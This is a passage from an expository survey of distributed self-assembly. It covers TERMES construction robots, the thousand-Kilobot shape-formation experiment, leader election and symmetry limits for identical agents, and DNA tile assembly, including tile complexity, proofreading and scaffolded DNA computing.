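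Petersen (2014), in *Collective Construction by Termite-Inspired Robots*, compared the system with a central controller that tracks the state of the whole structure. On a single path the controller offers no advantage, because every robot comes across the next open place. On a simulated structure of 341 bricks with many branches and merges, independent robots finished the first half in about twice the optimal time. Their efficiency fell once the structure was about 60% complete, when most branches no longer had room for a brick.

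### Three robots in a laboratory

The researchers built three robots, each 17.5 cm long, that used only onboard sensors. Infrared sensors read black-and-white patterns on the foam bricks, an accelerometer detected climbing, and ultrasound detected the structure's edge and other robots. Magnets and indentations in the bricks helped correct small errors in position.

In one demonstration, the three robots worked on a castle-like structure for 23 minutes without an error. According to Petersen's thesis, the castle was already partly built and the robots added the last four bricks. In another, they built an eight-brick trident from scratch in 31 minutes, also without an error. Petersen assigned each robot its own branch, so this run didn't test how well robots share the work when they choose branches at random.

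A longer test gives a better idea of reliability. One robot built a three-brick staircase ten times over four hours. According to Werfel and colleagues, it picked up a brick successfully in all 36 attempts and attached one in 27 of 30. It also completed 236 of 240 quarter turns on top of the structure. Six errors were serious enough that somebody had to put the robot back on the ground and reset it, which is one reset for every five bricks. The causes included dust on a sensor, a low battery that the robot failed to report, and a fall from the structure. (Petersen's list has seven serious errors, including a badly placed brick.)

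These rates are too high for large structures. If 10% of placements fail independently and nobody corrects them, the chance of placing eight bricks correctly is about 43%, and for 100 bricks it is less than 1 in 30,000. Petersen states that the algorithm does not tolerate errors, so success depends on the reliability of each physical action. The system also needed a smooth, level, black floor and steady light, and people had to reload the brick store and change the batteries.

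The experiments support the claim that real robots can carry out the rules, but they provide little evidence about large teams and none about large buildings. Robots might be able to correct errors by removing bricks as well as adding them. *Error Correction in Large-Scale Distributed Robotic Construction Systems* simulates climbing robots and describes an algorithm in which random decay of the structure eliminates errors.

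### Which structures the guarantee excludes

Werfel and colleagues could prove as much as they did because they restricted both the structures and the robots' movements. Every brick must rest on the ground or on another brick, so there are no roofs or overhangs. Robots must be able to reach every site by steps of one brick. They travel in only one direction between any two sites and circle the structure in only one direction, even when the opposite way would be shorter. Most of the physically possible intermediate configurations never occur.

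Some of these limits can be relaxed. Robots that can remove bricks can build a tall tower with two temporary staircases beside it, one for going up and one for going down. A robot that reaches the end of the full path still carrying its brick can conclude that everything is finished. It then switches to a second set of rules for removing the staircases from the top down. In Werfel and colleagues' version, the user has to specify the staircases.

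It can be hard to tell by eye whether a structure is possible. In *Compiler for Scalable Construction by the TERMES Robot Collective*, Deng, Hua and colleagues (2020) show two structures that differ at only one site, only one of which has a valid map. Robots could reach each site of the impossible structure, but every consistent building order would eventually require them to force a brick between two others. The 2014 compiler can take exponential time to detect that a structure is impossible. On one family of impossible structures, Deng and colleagues stopped it after 24 hours.

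Their faster compiler works backward by taking the finished structure apart, starting at the exit. It can remove a site if the site does not lie between two remaining sites, a robot could walk from it to the exit over sites already removed, and the remaining sites stay connected to the seed. The order of removal then determines the directions on the map. The compiler handled structures of up to a million bricks in about a minute on a laptop. Deng and colleagues proved that every map it produces is valid. They believe that a structure is impossible whenever the compiler fails, but give only an informal argument for this.

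Robots can take a very long time to build a structure even when their map is valid. In simulations of a 406-brick structure, robots that chose each branch with equal probability rarely visited some sites near the edge, which delayed construction at all the sites behind them. In one run, robots entered the structure almost 200,000 times before it was finished. Changing the probabilities so that no site was visited too rarely reduced the average to about 1,200 entries, without changing the map or the robots.

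Working backward also helps in two dimensions. *Pinch-Free Orientations of Polyomino Grid Graphs* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm by Fitzsimmons and Flatland that removes squares one at a time, always keeping the rest connected, then reverses the order to build the shape. It takes on the order of n<sup>2</sup> time for n squares. Here, robots bring modules in from outside through open space, so they don't need stairs.

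Other researchers have turned TERMES into a planning problem called *multi-agent collective construction*, in which a planner works out what each robot should do. *Reaching New Heights in Multi-Agent Collective Construction* (2024) studies how agents in this problem can use ramps to reach higher levels. *Action Duration Generalization for Exact Multi-Agent Collective Construction* (2023) describes one method that finds a sequence of pick-ups and deliveries, assigns them to agents and plans paths without collisions. Such plans can avoid the wasted trips of robots that choose at random, but unlike a TERMES map, they depend on team size and timing.

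### When the final structure is not fixed

A TERMES map has a *predetermined outcome*, meaning that the robots build the same structure whatever order they work in. Werfel and colleagues also wrote rules with *variable outcomes*, where the user specifies some features and the robots' choices determine the rest. In one example, robots build a branching network of paths one brick high, and the user doesn't know in advance where the branches will go. A robot that reaches the end of a path may turn left or right at random, and it adds a brick only if the surrounding area is empty. This keeps the aisles at least two bricks wide, so robots can pass each other and avoid deadlock.

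In a more elaborate version, each side path ends in a small fort, a small tower or a pair of staircases. The robots record the choice by raising one, two or three bricks along the path, and later robots count the raised bricks to learn what to build. The robots stop at one raised brick with probability 1/3. If they continue, they stop at two with probability 1/2 and otherwise raise a third, so each building is equally likely. They then construct the chosen building from an ordinary map with a predetermined outcome.

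*Multi-Agent Coordination Through Stigmergy for Canal Network Formation on Real Terrain* (2026) goes further by giving its agents no map of the desired canals and no target shape for the ground, so there is no blueprint to compare with the result. To get a guarantee about such a system, a user has to specify some other property that every acceptable result must have, such as the minimum width of the aisles between TERMES paths.

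## A thousand Kilobots forming a shape, and the limits of identical robots

Werfel and colleagues tested TERMES with three robots. Later in 2014, a project from the same Harvard laboratory had 1,024 robots, called Kilobots, arrange themselves into a chosen shape on a table. The robots themselves make up the shape, so they carry no bricks. In *Programmable Self-assembly in a Thousand-Robot Swarm* (2014), Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal give every robot the same program and the same picture of the target, except for four specially programmed robots that a person places by hand. Theorems about identical agents help explain why the other robots need these four.

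### How a robot finds its place

A Kilobot is a few centimeters wide and slides on stiff legs, driven by two vibration motors. It can't measure how far it has moved. It communicates by reflecting infrared light off the table, over a range of about three robot widths. The strength of a signal indicates how far away the sender is, but not in which direction.

The program combines three behaviors. In *edge-following*, a robot moves around the outside of a group by monitoring its distance from stationary robots on the edge. These distance measurements give the robot feedback that its motors don't provide.

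In *gradient formation*, each robot estimates its distance from the four special robots, called seeds, using a count that spreads from robot to robot, like the one in Nagpal's folding sheets.

*Localization* gives a robot its coordinates. Robots that already have coordinates transmit them, and a newcomer measures its distance to each sender. One distance places the newcomer on a circle, and a second narrows its position to two points. The distance to a third sender, not in line with the first two, determines which point is correct. The newcomer can then serve as a reference for others.

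The robots start packed together in a group of any shape, and the user places the four seeds beside it. Robots compare their gradient numbers with their neighbors' to find out whether they are on the outer edge. Those on the edge set off at random times, which limits congestion, and follow the edge to the seeds. There they compute their coordinates and compare them with the picture.

A robot outside the shape keeps following the edge. Once inside, it continues until it is about to leave the shape or is next to a stationary robot with the same gradient number, then stops permanently.

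This rule fills the shape in layers. Suppose robots travel from left to right along a finished row of robots numbered 4, which gives each traveler the number 5. The first meets no other 5, so it stops at the right-hand border of the shape. The second stops behind the first, and so on until the row is full. The next robot travels along the row of 5s, so its number is 6. No robot needs to know how many others there are or which place it will take.

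The Kilobots run the same program for every shape and take a picture of the shape as data, so there is little to compile, although the laboratory calls this a demonstration of global-to-local compilers at scale. As in TERMES, each robot stores the whole goal in memory. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that the robots will form any shape that is in one piece and has no holes, with some restrictions that make edge-following possible.

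### Two shapes in about 12 hours each

*A self-organizing thousand-robot swarm*, an account of the project from Harvard's own Wyss Institute, describes the 1,024 robots forming a five-pointed sea star and the letter K in runs of about 12 hours each. The researchers also ran 11 trials with smaller groups. Every trial produced the complete shape without anyone recharging or reprogramming a robot.

The shapes were recognizable but not exact. The researchers measured the errors by using a camera to compare each robot's true position with the coordinates it had calculated. Because robots calculate their coordinates from those of other robots, small errors can accumulate and warp the whole shape. The packing also had small defects. When about 100 robots formed the same rectangle ten times, the accuracy was similar each time but the packing pattern varied considerably. The algorithm allows this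 variation because the picture specifies a boundary, not a position for each robot.

Two successful runs show that the method can work with 1,024 robots, but not how reliably. A method that failed half the time would still have a one in four chance of succeeding twice in a row.

### Faults that robots detect through their neighbors

Rare faults become common in a large group. A 12-hour run with 1,024 robots adds up to 12,288 robot-hours, so a fault that occurs once every 5,000 robot-hours would be expected two or three times. Rubenstein and colleagues found that such faults could stop the idealized algorithm. For example, a robot with a failed motor blocks every robot following the edge behind it. A stationary robot that is pushed out of place keeps transmitting its old coordinates, and later robots use them to calculate their own positions.

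A Kilobot has no internal sensor for either fault, but both affect its distances to its neighbors. If a robot is trying to move and these distances stay the same, it is stuck. It can then reset its motors and try again, or signal other robots to go around it. If the distances change while a robot should be stationary, it has been pushed and can recalculate its position. Rubenstein and colleagues call this *cooperative monitoring* and say it was essential for running the large experiments without human help.

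The experiments also revealed two effects that idealized models don't predict. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots, and the starting group eroded unevenly because passing robots accidentally pushed stationary ones, creating sharp corners that caused more collisions. Neither effect prevented the robots from finishing the shape.

This robustness is weaker than that of the self-repairing line of cells. A Kilobot that has joined the shape never moves again, so the group doesn't rebuild a shape that has lost a large piece. The researchers left recovery from large-scale damage, and better detection of malfunctioning robots, to future work.

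### Why four identical processes cannot elect a leader

*Leader election* is the simplest version of the task the Kilobots would face if they had to choose their own seeds. Exactly one agent must become the leader, and every other agent must register that it is not the leader. *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors* (Angluin, 1980) was the first paper to show that identical agents often can't do this.

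Suppose four processes, A, B, C and D, form a ring and act in synchronized steps. They have no unique IDs, make no random choices and start in the same state. Each could claim leadership if neither neighbor is claiming it, and withdraw if a neighbor is.

| Beat | State of A, B, C and D | What each receives from its neighbors | What each does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All waiting | No claims | Claims |
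| 2 | All claiming | Two claims | Withdraws |
| 3 | All waiting | No claims | Claims |

Every other deterministic rule fails for the same reason. If the four are in the same state, they send and receive the same messages and calculate the same next state. By induction they are in the same state after every beat, so if one becomes the leader, all four do. The lecture notes *Leader Election* point out that knowing the size of the ring or being able to tell clockwise from counterclockwise doesn't help the processes.

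Irregular timing doesn't help if the rule has to work under every timing, because the processes may act in lockstep. Some models exclude this by letting only one process act at a time, after reading its neighbors' current states. Boldi, Shammah and colleagues explain in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks* that two processes joined by a single link can then elect a leader. For instance, whichever acts first can become the leader.

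The ring of four remains unsolvable even then. Suppose A acts first and C second. They aren't neighbors, so A's move doesn't affect what C reads, and C makes the same change as A. B and then D act next, with the same result. If this order repeats, A matches C and B matches D at the end of every round, so there can never be exactly one leader. Angluin's theorem covers all rings of composite length, since these can be divided into matching groups whose members are not neighbors. Rings of prime length can't be divided this way, and Burns and Pachl later found a rule that elects a leader in them.

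### Which patterns identical robots can form

Robots that can see one another may be able to tell themselves apart by their positions. In *Distributed Anonymous Mobile Robots*, Suzuki and Yamashita (1999) worked out when this is possible. Their robots are points that look alike, run the same deterministic program and act at unpredictable times. Each can see all the others and remember everything it has seen. The robots agree on which way is counterclockwise, but each has its own origin, unit of length and x-axis.

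Suppose four robots stand at the corners of a square, and each one's x-axis points to the next robot counterclockwise. All four see the same thing, so if they act at the same time, they make the same move relative to their own axes. The square can turn, grow or shrink to a point, but it can't become any other pattern. If all four x-axes point east instead, each robot sees something different, and they can form any pattern.

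The general theorem depends on each robot's *view*, which is how the whole arrangement, including everyone's axes, looks from that robot. Let m be the size of the largest group of robots with the same view. If m is 1, the robots can form any pattern. Otherwise, they can form exactly those patterns that divide into regular polygons with m corners and a common center. The proof that they can't form other patterns resembles Angluin's argument, because robots with the same view start at the corners of such a polygon and keep forming one as long as they act in lockstep.

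For the other half, the robots have to learn one another's axes without sending messages. Each robot moves along its own x-axis until it has seen every other robot change position at least twice. By then, every other robot has seen it in at least two places and can work out the direction of its x-axis. A robot can also communicate a number x by moving at an angle of (1 − 1/2<sup>x</sup>) × 360°, so 1 becomes 180° and 2 becomes 270°. Once the robots know all the views, they can put them in order and use that order to assign positions.

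If a rule has to work from every starting arrangement, the robots can form only a single point or a regular polygon with one robot at each corner, because they may start in such a polygon and all have the same view. Suzuki and Yamashita introduce the problem with a teacher who wants 100 children to form a circle without any marks on the ground. If the children behaved like these robots, they could always form a circle but not always a straight line.

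Later work states the condition in terms of positions alone. The *symmetricity* of a set of points is the largest k for which the points can be divided into regular polygons with k corners, all centered at the center of the smallest circle that encloses the whole set. Two opposite points count as a polygon with two corners. If a point lies at the center, the symmetricity is 1. *Hardwired Pattern Formation by Mobile Robots with Common Unit Distance* (Kojima, Tixeuil and Yamauchi, 2026) states the rule that robots can form a target exactly when the symmetricity of their starting positions divides that of the target. The rule holds regardless of the robots' memory or timing, except when two robots have to meet at a point.

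| Start with four robots | Symmetricity | Can they form a square (4)? | A non-square rectangle (2)? | An irregular pattern (1)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Non-square rectangle | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Irregular pattern | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equilateral triangle with a robot at the center | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The center of rotation is an exception (last row) because a robot there may be able to break the symmetry by moving away, as *Arbitrary Pattern Formation on Infinite Grid by Asynchronous Oblivious Robots* (2018) explains.

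The rule also applies to large groups. A perfect 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 robots has a symmetricity of 4, while a letter K has a symmetricity of 1, so identical deterministic robots have no guaranteed way to turn the grid into a K. Accepting an approximate K wouldn't help. According to *Pattern Formation by Robots with Inaccurate Movements* (2020), a rule that could approximate every pattern as closely as desired would also let the robots elect a leader, which the symmetry makes impossible.

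Real Kilobots don't start in a perfect grid, but they would have trouble using the irregularities because each one detects only its close neighbors. *Forming Large Patterns with Local Robots in the OBLOT Model* (2024) studies robots with a limited viewing range and no memory.

### What it costs to break the symmetry

One special robot is enough if the robots can see the whole group. Dieudonné, Petit and Villain proved in *Leader Election Problem Versus Pattern Formation Problem* (2009) that four or more robots that agree on which direction is clockwise can form any pattern if and only if they can elect a leader. This holds even if the robots have no memory and act asynchronously.

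In this method, the robots first move so that the leader is closer than any other robot to the center of their smallest enclosing circle, but not exactly at the center. The circle then provides an origin and a unit of length, and the line from the center to the leader provides a direction. The other robots fill the pattern from the outside inward, without changing the circle or coming closer to its center than the leader.

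A Kilobot can't see such a circle. It needs distances to three robots with known coordinates, and the first Kilobots to arrive can get these only from the seeds. The seeds also determine whether the shape is mirrored, since a K and its mirror image have the same internal distances. However, somebody has to program the seeds and put them in the right places, and all the other coordinates depend on them. The seeds also mark where the structure should be, like the seed brick in TERMES. An elected leader couldn't replace them in this role, because the robots can't learn from an election where the user wants the shape.

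A shared compass also removes the obstacle, since no two robots then have the same view. Suzuki and Yamashita conclude that some patterns are difficult because the robots have trouble agreeing on a direction. However, the compass is an extra sensor that every robot has to rely on.

Processes with distinct names can elect a leader, but they have to exchange messages to do it. On a ring, each process can send its name clockwise and pass on only names higher than any it has seen, including its own. The process that gets its own name back is the leader. If the names are 3, 1, 4 and 2 in clockwise order, this takes eight messages, four of which carry the name 4.

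The number of messages can grow with the square of the number of processes, n. A better method, described in *Leader Election*, needs on the order of n log n messages. For asynchronous rings whose size the processes don't know, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. When n is a power of two, any method for these rings needs at least (n/4)(log<sub>2</sub> n + 1) messages in the worst case, or 2,816 for 1,024 processes.

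If the processes share a common beat and know the ring size n, they can elect a leader with n messages, because they also learn something from hearing nothing. The process with name v waits for v periods of n beats each, and declares itself leader if it has heard nothing by then. If the lowest name among 1,024 processes is 1,000,000, they have to wait about a billion beats. Somebody also has to assign the names, and Boldi and colleagues note that names can get lost or corrupted.

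Random choices can replace names at the cost of some uncertainty. If each of 1,024 processes picks a random 20-bit number, the chance of a tie for the lowest is only about 1 in 2,000. More bits make a tie less likely, and the processes can draw again if one occurs. (Randomness also helps with consensus, where the FLP theorem rules out a deterministic guarantee.)

Random choices aren't enough to elect a single leader if the processes have no information about how many of them there are. In a ring of six, opposite processes may happen to get the same random results every time. Each process then gets the same information as it would in a ring of three, so a rule that elects one leader in the ring of three elects two in the ring of six. An estimate of the ring's size that is off by less than a factor of two avoids this problem.

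### Shape formation in 2025 and 2026

The Kilobots were slow partly because most of them had to wait. *Mean-Shift Theory and Its Applications in Swarm Robotics* (2025) criticizes as inefficient any method in which only the robots on the edge of a swarm can move. *Meanshift Shape Formation Control Using Discrete Mass Distribution* (2026) tested a different approach, in which ten real robots formed an S within 45 seconds. The researchers then removed four robots, and the remaining six re-formed the S in 45 seconds. When the four returned, all ten formed it again in another 45 seconds. Kilobots that have stopped can't adapt like this, but the test used only about 1% as many robots. The method also uses a shape of fixed size, so a growing swarm eventually runs out of room.

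Several recent systems leave part of the work to a central planner. In *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Robotic Swarms* (2025), the planner assigns targets to the robots, which then find their own way and avoid collisions. In simulation, wheeled robots changed from a rectangle to an arrowhead without colliding. Because the planner gives the robots different targets, they don't have to break symmetry themselves. The method is intended for places where satellite positioning is available, and for shapes without holes.

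*A Centralized Planning and Distributed Execution Method for Shape Filling* (2025) builds on the layers in the Kilobot algorithm and can form shapes with holes. Its robots don't need global coordinates. The paper proves the method correct for robots on a hexagonal grid and includes simulations of complex shapes.

Small robot boats from MIT called FloatForm assemble into structures and rearrange themselves. Gordon (2026), in *Tiny robot boats build floating structures*, suggests that the technology could lead to temporary platforms, markets or stages. Nandi (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Miniature Robot Boats Use Hybrid Control to Form Reconfigurable Aquatic Swarms*, describes tests in controlled conditions in which the boats used both onboard control and light central planning.

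In theoretical work, Kojima and colleagues added the requirement that the pattern have a specified size, which matters for real robots. In earlier theorems, the robots could form it at any scale. The new results assume that all the robots use the same unit of length.

The case of two robots without memory shows how much the exact goal matters. If either one or both may act at each step, no rule guarantees that they will meet at a point. Moving to the other robot's position fails when both act, because they swap places, and moving to the midpoint fails when only one acts, because it stops halfway to the other.

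But the same two robots can always end up a chosen distance d apart, as long as d isn't zero. If they start 3d apart, for example, the rule can be to move 2d toward the other robot. They end up d apart whether one robot acts or both do, because if both act, they pass each other. Kojima and colleagues extended this to every starting distance. They also proved that the task becomes impossible for large enough d if the robots are fully asynchronous, and possible again if each robot carries a light that can show two colors.

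## DNA tiles that assemble into a chosen shape

A DNA tile is a small piece of DNA with four sticky sides, each of which binds to a matching side of another tile. It drifts at random until it fits somewhere. Unlike a Kilobot, it can't store a picture of the target or calculate its own coordinates, so an engineer can specify the shape only by choosing which tiles to put in the test tube. Theorists know roughly how many types of tile this takes for squares and for shapes in general.

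### One rule for every tile

Erik Winfree's *abstract Tile Assembly Model*, from 1998, treats the tiles as squares on a grid. Each side has a label and a strength of 0, 1 or 2, and tiles don't rotate. The supply of every type is unlimited. Growth starts from a *seed*, and attached tiles never leave. A new tile can attach at an empty place if the strengths of its matching sides add up to at least a threshold, usually 2. A side that doesn't match its neighbor adds nothing to this total, but it doesn't prevent the tile from attaching.

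*Powers and Limitations of Synchronous Self-Assembly* (2026) writes a tile system as (T, σ, τ), where T is the finite set of tile types, σ is the seed and τ is the threshold. All tiles follow the same local rule, so T is the program. In the standard model, tiles attach one at a time in any order. A tile system *uniquely produces* a structure if every order ends in that structure. A TERMES map likewise leads to the same structure whatever the order of work.

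### A counter made of tiles

Suppose the threshold is 2 and the seed is at the bottom right. Tiles with strength-2 sides extend a bottom row to the left and a border column upward, since one match is enough for them to attach. Every tile in the bottom row has a 0 on top, and every tile in the border has a 1 on its left. Four more types, whose sides all have strength 1, fill the space between:

| Label on the bottom (old digit) | Label on the right (carry in) | Label on top (new digit) | Label on the left (carry out) |
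|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These are the rules for adding 1 to a binary number. In the first row above the bottom, the rightmost place has a 0 below it and a 1 to its right, so only the second type fits. It has a 1 on top and passes a 0 to the left, so the remaining places in the row take the first type. In the next row, the rightmost place has a 1 below it and a 1 to its right, so the fourth type attaches. It has a 0 on top and carries a 1 to the left, where the neighboring place becomes a 1. From the bottom up, the rows in the three columns next to the border read 000, 001, 010, 011, 100 and so on.

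The calculation depends on *cooperative binding*, in which a tile needs two matches at once to attach. Two tile types have a 0 on the bottom, and the label on the right determines which one fits. With a threshold of 1, either could attach, and the counter would fill with wrong digits.

Checking every order in which the tiles could attach would be impractical even for a small structure. Soloveichik and Winfree (2007), in *Complexity of Self-Assembled Shapes*, proved that checking one order can be enough. If each tile in that order attaches with exactly the threshold strength, and no other tile type could have taken its place, the system uniquely produces that structure.

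### How many types a square needs

N<sup>2</sup> tile types, one for each position, can always assemble into an N by N square. Built this way, a square with 1,000 tiles on each side would need a million types, each with its own DNA sequences.

Rothemund and Winfree showed in 2000 that a counter reduces the number of tile types to about log<sub>2</sub> N plus a fixed number. The starting row holds a chosen binary number, with one tile type per digit, and the counter stops when it runs out of digits. For example, a four-digit counter that starts at 6 stops at 15, so it is ten rows high. A diagonal line of tiles then moves one place sideways for each place up, which makes the width equal to the height, and a few more types fill in the rest. For a side of 1,000 tiles, the starting number has about ten digits.

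They also proved that most squares can't assemble from far fewer types than this, by counting the possible descriptions of tile sets. In Soloveichik and Winfree's version, fully describing n tile types takes 4n⌈log<sub>2</sub> 4n⌉ + 16n bits, which covers the label on every side and the combinations of sides that reach the threshold. Squares of different sizes need different descriptions, and most numbers N have no description much shorter than their log<sub>2</sub> N binary digits. So n log n must be at least proportional to log N, and n must therefore be at least proportional to log N / log log N. Some exceptional numbers, such as 2 raised to the power 2<sup>100</sup>, have short descriptions, and squares of those sizes can assemble from fewer types.

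Adleman and colleagues closed the remaining gap in 2001 with a construction that uses on the order of log N / log log N tile types. Choosing one type out of many can convey several digits, so they packed a block of digits into each tile of the starting row and added tiles that unpack it. Longer blocks mean fewer tiles in the starting row but more types for unpacking, because there must be types for every possible block.

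The saving appears only for long inputs. By Soloveichik and Winfree's formula, 1,000 digits could need up to 1,054 tile types, which is no improvement on one type per digit, while 10,000 digits need at most 8,144 (plus a fixed number in each case). A square whose side length has 10,000 binary digits would be far larger than the observable universe, but the starting row can also encode a program, and programs of that length are common.

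### The shortest program for a shape

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a shape is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a list of its squares. Soloveichik and Winfree treat a shape and its enlargements as the same, so the program may print it, and the tiles may build it, at any scale. Let K be the shape's complexity and n the smallest number of tile types that uniquely produces it. Soloveichik and Winfree proved that n log n lies between about K/4 and 15K, apart from additive constants.

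One half of the theorem turns a tile set into a program that prints the shape. The program consists of a short, fixed simulator of tile assembly and a description of the tile set, so the shortest program that prints the shape can't be longer than these two combined.

The other half turns a program into tiles, and it works as a compiler:

1. Each square of the shape becomes a block of c by c tiles. The tiles at the center of the first block contain the program in packed form.
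2. As this block grows, it simulates a Turing machine. Each row of tiles is the machine's tape at one moment, just as each row of the counter is one number.
3. The machine runs the program to obtain the list of squares. It then plans a branching route that reaches all of them from the first block.
4. Each new block receives the plan and its own location through one side. It calculates which of its other three sides should start another block, and passes the plan on through those sides.

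Each block holds roughly the same information as a Kilobot, although no single tile contains it. A block has to be large enough to fit its calculation, so the scale c grows as a polynomial in the program's running time.

A larger version of a shape can need fewer tile types. A line one tile wide and a million tiles long needs a million types, because if a type occurred twice, the stretch between its two appearances could repeat forever. If the line is 25 times as wide and 25 times as long, it has room for tiles that count its length, and a few dozen types are enough.

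The description of the shape can also be stored outside the tiles. *Reducing Tile Complexity for the Self-Assembly of Scaled Shapes Through Temperature Programming* (2009) gives a fixed set of tile types that can build an enlarged version of any shape. The user encodes a program for the shape as a sequence of temperature changes, which raise and lower the binding threshold as the structure grows. The number of changes is proportional to the length of the program.

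Short descriptions also matter in the forward problem. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) studies how a structure's complexity and symmetry relate to the probability that a set of assembly rules produces it. Earlier work on two-dimensional tiles found a bias toward simple shapes.

### Why no program can always find the smallest set

Soloveichik and Winfree's compiler produces a working tile set for any shape, but not always the smallest one. They proved that no program can calculate the minimum number of tile types for every shape when the shape can be built at any scale.

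Suppose such a program existed. By the theorem, the number of types gives a lower limit on K. A second program could go through all shapes until it found one whose lower limit was at least a million bits, and print it. This second program consists of a fixed text and the number one million, which takes only 20 bits to write. If the whole program is 50,000 bits long, it prints a shape that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the fixed text is longer than a million bits, a larger target number gives the same contradiction.

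Simulating every smaller tile set may not show whether one of them builds the shape at some scale, because a structure that is still growing might stop later at a larger scale or never stop, and no general test can distinguish the two. At a fixed size, a set that outgrows the target has failed, so an exhaustive search can find the smallest set. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For squares of a fixed size, Chen, Doty and Seki found a polynomial-time method in *Program Size and Temperature in Self-Assembly*.

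### How a wrong tile becomes permanent

Real tiles sometimes attach by a single side, and they also fall off. Winfree's *kinetic* model includes both effects. Tiles arrive at a rate proportional to their concentration and leave at a rate that falls exponentially with the total strength of their bonds. Each additional bond of the same strength multiplies the average time a tile stays attached by the same factor.

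Suppose a tile of each type arrives at an open place once a second on average, a tile with two bonds stays for two seconds, and a tile with one bond stays for two milliseconds. Most wrong tiles leave almost immediately, but about 0.2% of the time another tile arrives next to the wrong one during those two milliseconds and binds both to it and to the rest of the structure. The wrong tile then has two bonds and is as hard to remove as a correct one. Later tiles still attach according to their rule, but their input is the wrong digit, so one such tile in the counter can change every number above it.

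Slower growth reduces errors because it gives wrong tiles more time to leave. Winfree and Bekbolatov introduced *proofreading tiles*, which also reduce errors. A 2-by-2 block of these tiles replaces each original tile, so every digit passes through two sides instead of one. The sides inside each block have labels that occur in no other block.

If a tile from the wrong block attaches first, the next tile has to match both that tile's inner label and a correct digit from outside. No tile type matches both, so the block can't be completed without a second wrong attachment. Growth pauses, which gives the first tile time to detach. If each wrong attachment had an independent chance of 1 in 500, two together would have a chance of 1 in 250,000. However, this design requires four times as many tile types and makes the structure twice as long and twice as wide.

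### 355 tile types and 21 circuits

Until 2019, experiments of this kind had used at most 22 types of tile, designed for one task at a time. In *Diverse and robust molecular algorithms using reprogrammable DNA self-assembly*, Woods, Doty and colleagues (2019) made a library of 355 tile types from which a user can select a program. Each tile is a single strand of 42 DNA bases. The tiles grow into a tube that carries six bits along its length, and each layer calculates new bits from those in the layer before.

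The user chooses a logic gate for each of seven positions around the tube, which allows 2<sup>44</sup> circuits, or about 18 trillion. A compiler turns each two-input gate into four abstract tiles, one for each pair of input bits, and then turns those four into 16 proofreading tiles. A circuit without random choices uses about 100 of the 355 tile types.

To run a circuit, the researchers mixed its tiles with folded-DNA seeds that encoded the six input bits. They cooled the mixture from 90 °C to just under 51 °C and left it for at least a day. They then opened the tubes that the tiles had formed, marked the 1s and examined the result with an atomic force microscope.

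One circuit sorts the bits the way people can line up by height, comparing neighbors on alternate beats. Another determines whether the number of 1s is odd, and gave the right answer for all 64 possible inputs. Circuits can also make random choices if the mixture contains two tile types that fit the same place. One such circuit used tiles as a biased coin. It tossed the coin twice, started again if the results matched, and otherwise output the second result, which produced nearly even odds.

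All 21 circuits worked on the first try, although Woods and colleagues had thought of only three of them when they ordered the DNA. They observed 1,419 errors in an estimated 4,600,351 attachments, or about 0.03%. If errors are independent, about 73% of tubes with 1,000 tiles have no errors, but only about 5% of tubes with 10,000 tiles do. In one sorting run, a stray 1 attached and later layers sorted it along with the others, so the output had three 1s instead of two. Only 61.1% of the seeds grew a tube, which was the other main weakness.

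The smallest tile set may not be the best one. In a preliminary test for this experiment, the researchers reused tile types on different rows wherever the logic allowed it, and this didn't work. Separate types for each row help prevent tubes from forming without a seed.

These circuits change the pattern on a tube but not its shape. In *Universal 3D nanoscale assembly with DNA polycubes* (November 2026), Diep, Liu and colleagues described a small set of DNA cubes that can join to form any chosen three-dimensional shape. One example was a Menger cube, a fractal full of square holes.

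### Making the right answer the most stable one

Proofreading makes a wrong tile less likely to become locked in. *A Thermodynamically Favoured Molecular Computer* (Stérin, Eshra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which wrong tiles don't stay locked in, because the correct result is the most stable configuration. This system, the Scaffolded DNA Computer, ran ten programs, including one that adds two 25-bit numbers.

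The tiles bind to a long strand of DNA, the *scaffold*, and to their neighbors. In the simplest program, which copies a bit, a fixed tile at the left end contains the input. At every other position, a 0 tile and a 1 tile compete to bind. The output is locally checkable because the only full row with no mismatch between neighbors is the one in which every tile has the fixed tile's bit.

Suppose the input is 0 and the row reads 0001111. It has one mismatch, between the third and fourth tiles. If a 0 replaces the fourth tile, the mismatch moves right, and if a 1 replaces the third, it moves left. Neither change affects the number of mismatches, so the mismatch moves back and forth at random. It can't get past the fixed tile at the left end, but when it reaches the right end it disappears, and creating a new one would require energy. The row therefore corrects itself from any starting configuration,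 as the self-repairing line of cells does.

Petrack, Evans and colleagues proved in *Scaling up Thermodynamically Favoured Scaffolded DNA Computing by Sculpting the Energy Landscape* (2026) that, in a simplified model with N positions, this takes at most about N<sup>2</sup> replacements on average. When they included the time tiles take to fall off, the total time grew in proportion to N<sup>3</sup>. In the experiments, 16-bit computations took less than a minute and 25-bit additions took several hours. The same DNA could run 25 computations in succession.

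The most stable configuration can also be the wrong one. If the bond between two 1s is 2% stronger than the bond between two 0s, a 0 followed entirely by 1s is more stable than a row of 0s on a scaffold with more than 52 positions. The extra strength of the bonds between 1s outweighs the single mismatch. For about one in 2<sup>50</sup> inputs, the 25-bit adder got stuck in a wrong configuration. Petrack and colleagues showed how to rewrite many programs so that configurations with equally many mismatches have almost equal energy. The rewriting multiplies the length of the scaffold by the number of labels that the tiles use to bind to their neighbors.

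A scaffold also limits what the tiles can compute. Tiles on a plane can simulate any Turing machine, but most scaffold programs so far work from left to right, and Petrack and colleagues proved that such programs are limited to problems solvable with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Scaffolds also need many more types of tile because every position has its own binding sequence. Copying a bit along N positions takes 2N − 1 types, while two types could copy it along a line of any length in Winfree's abstract model.

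## Searching for local rules by trial, evolution and code generation

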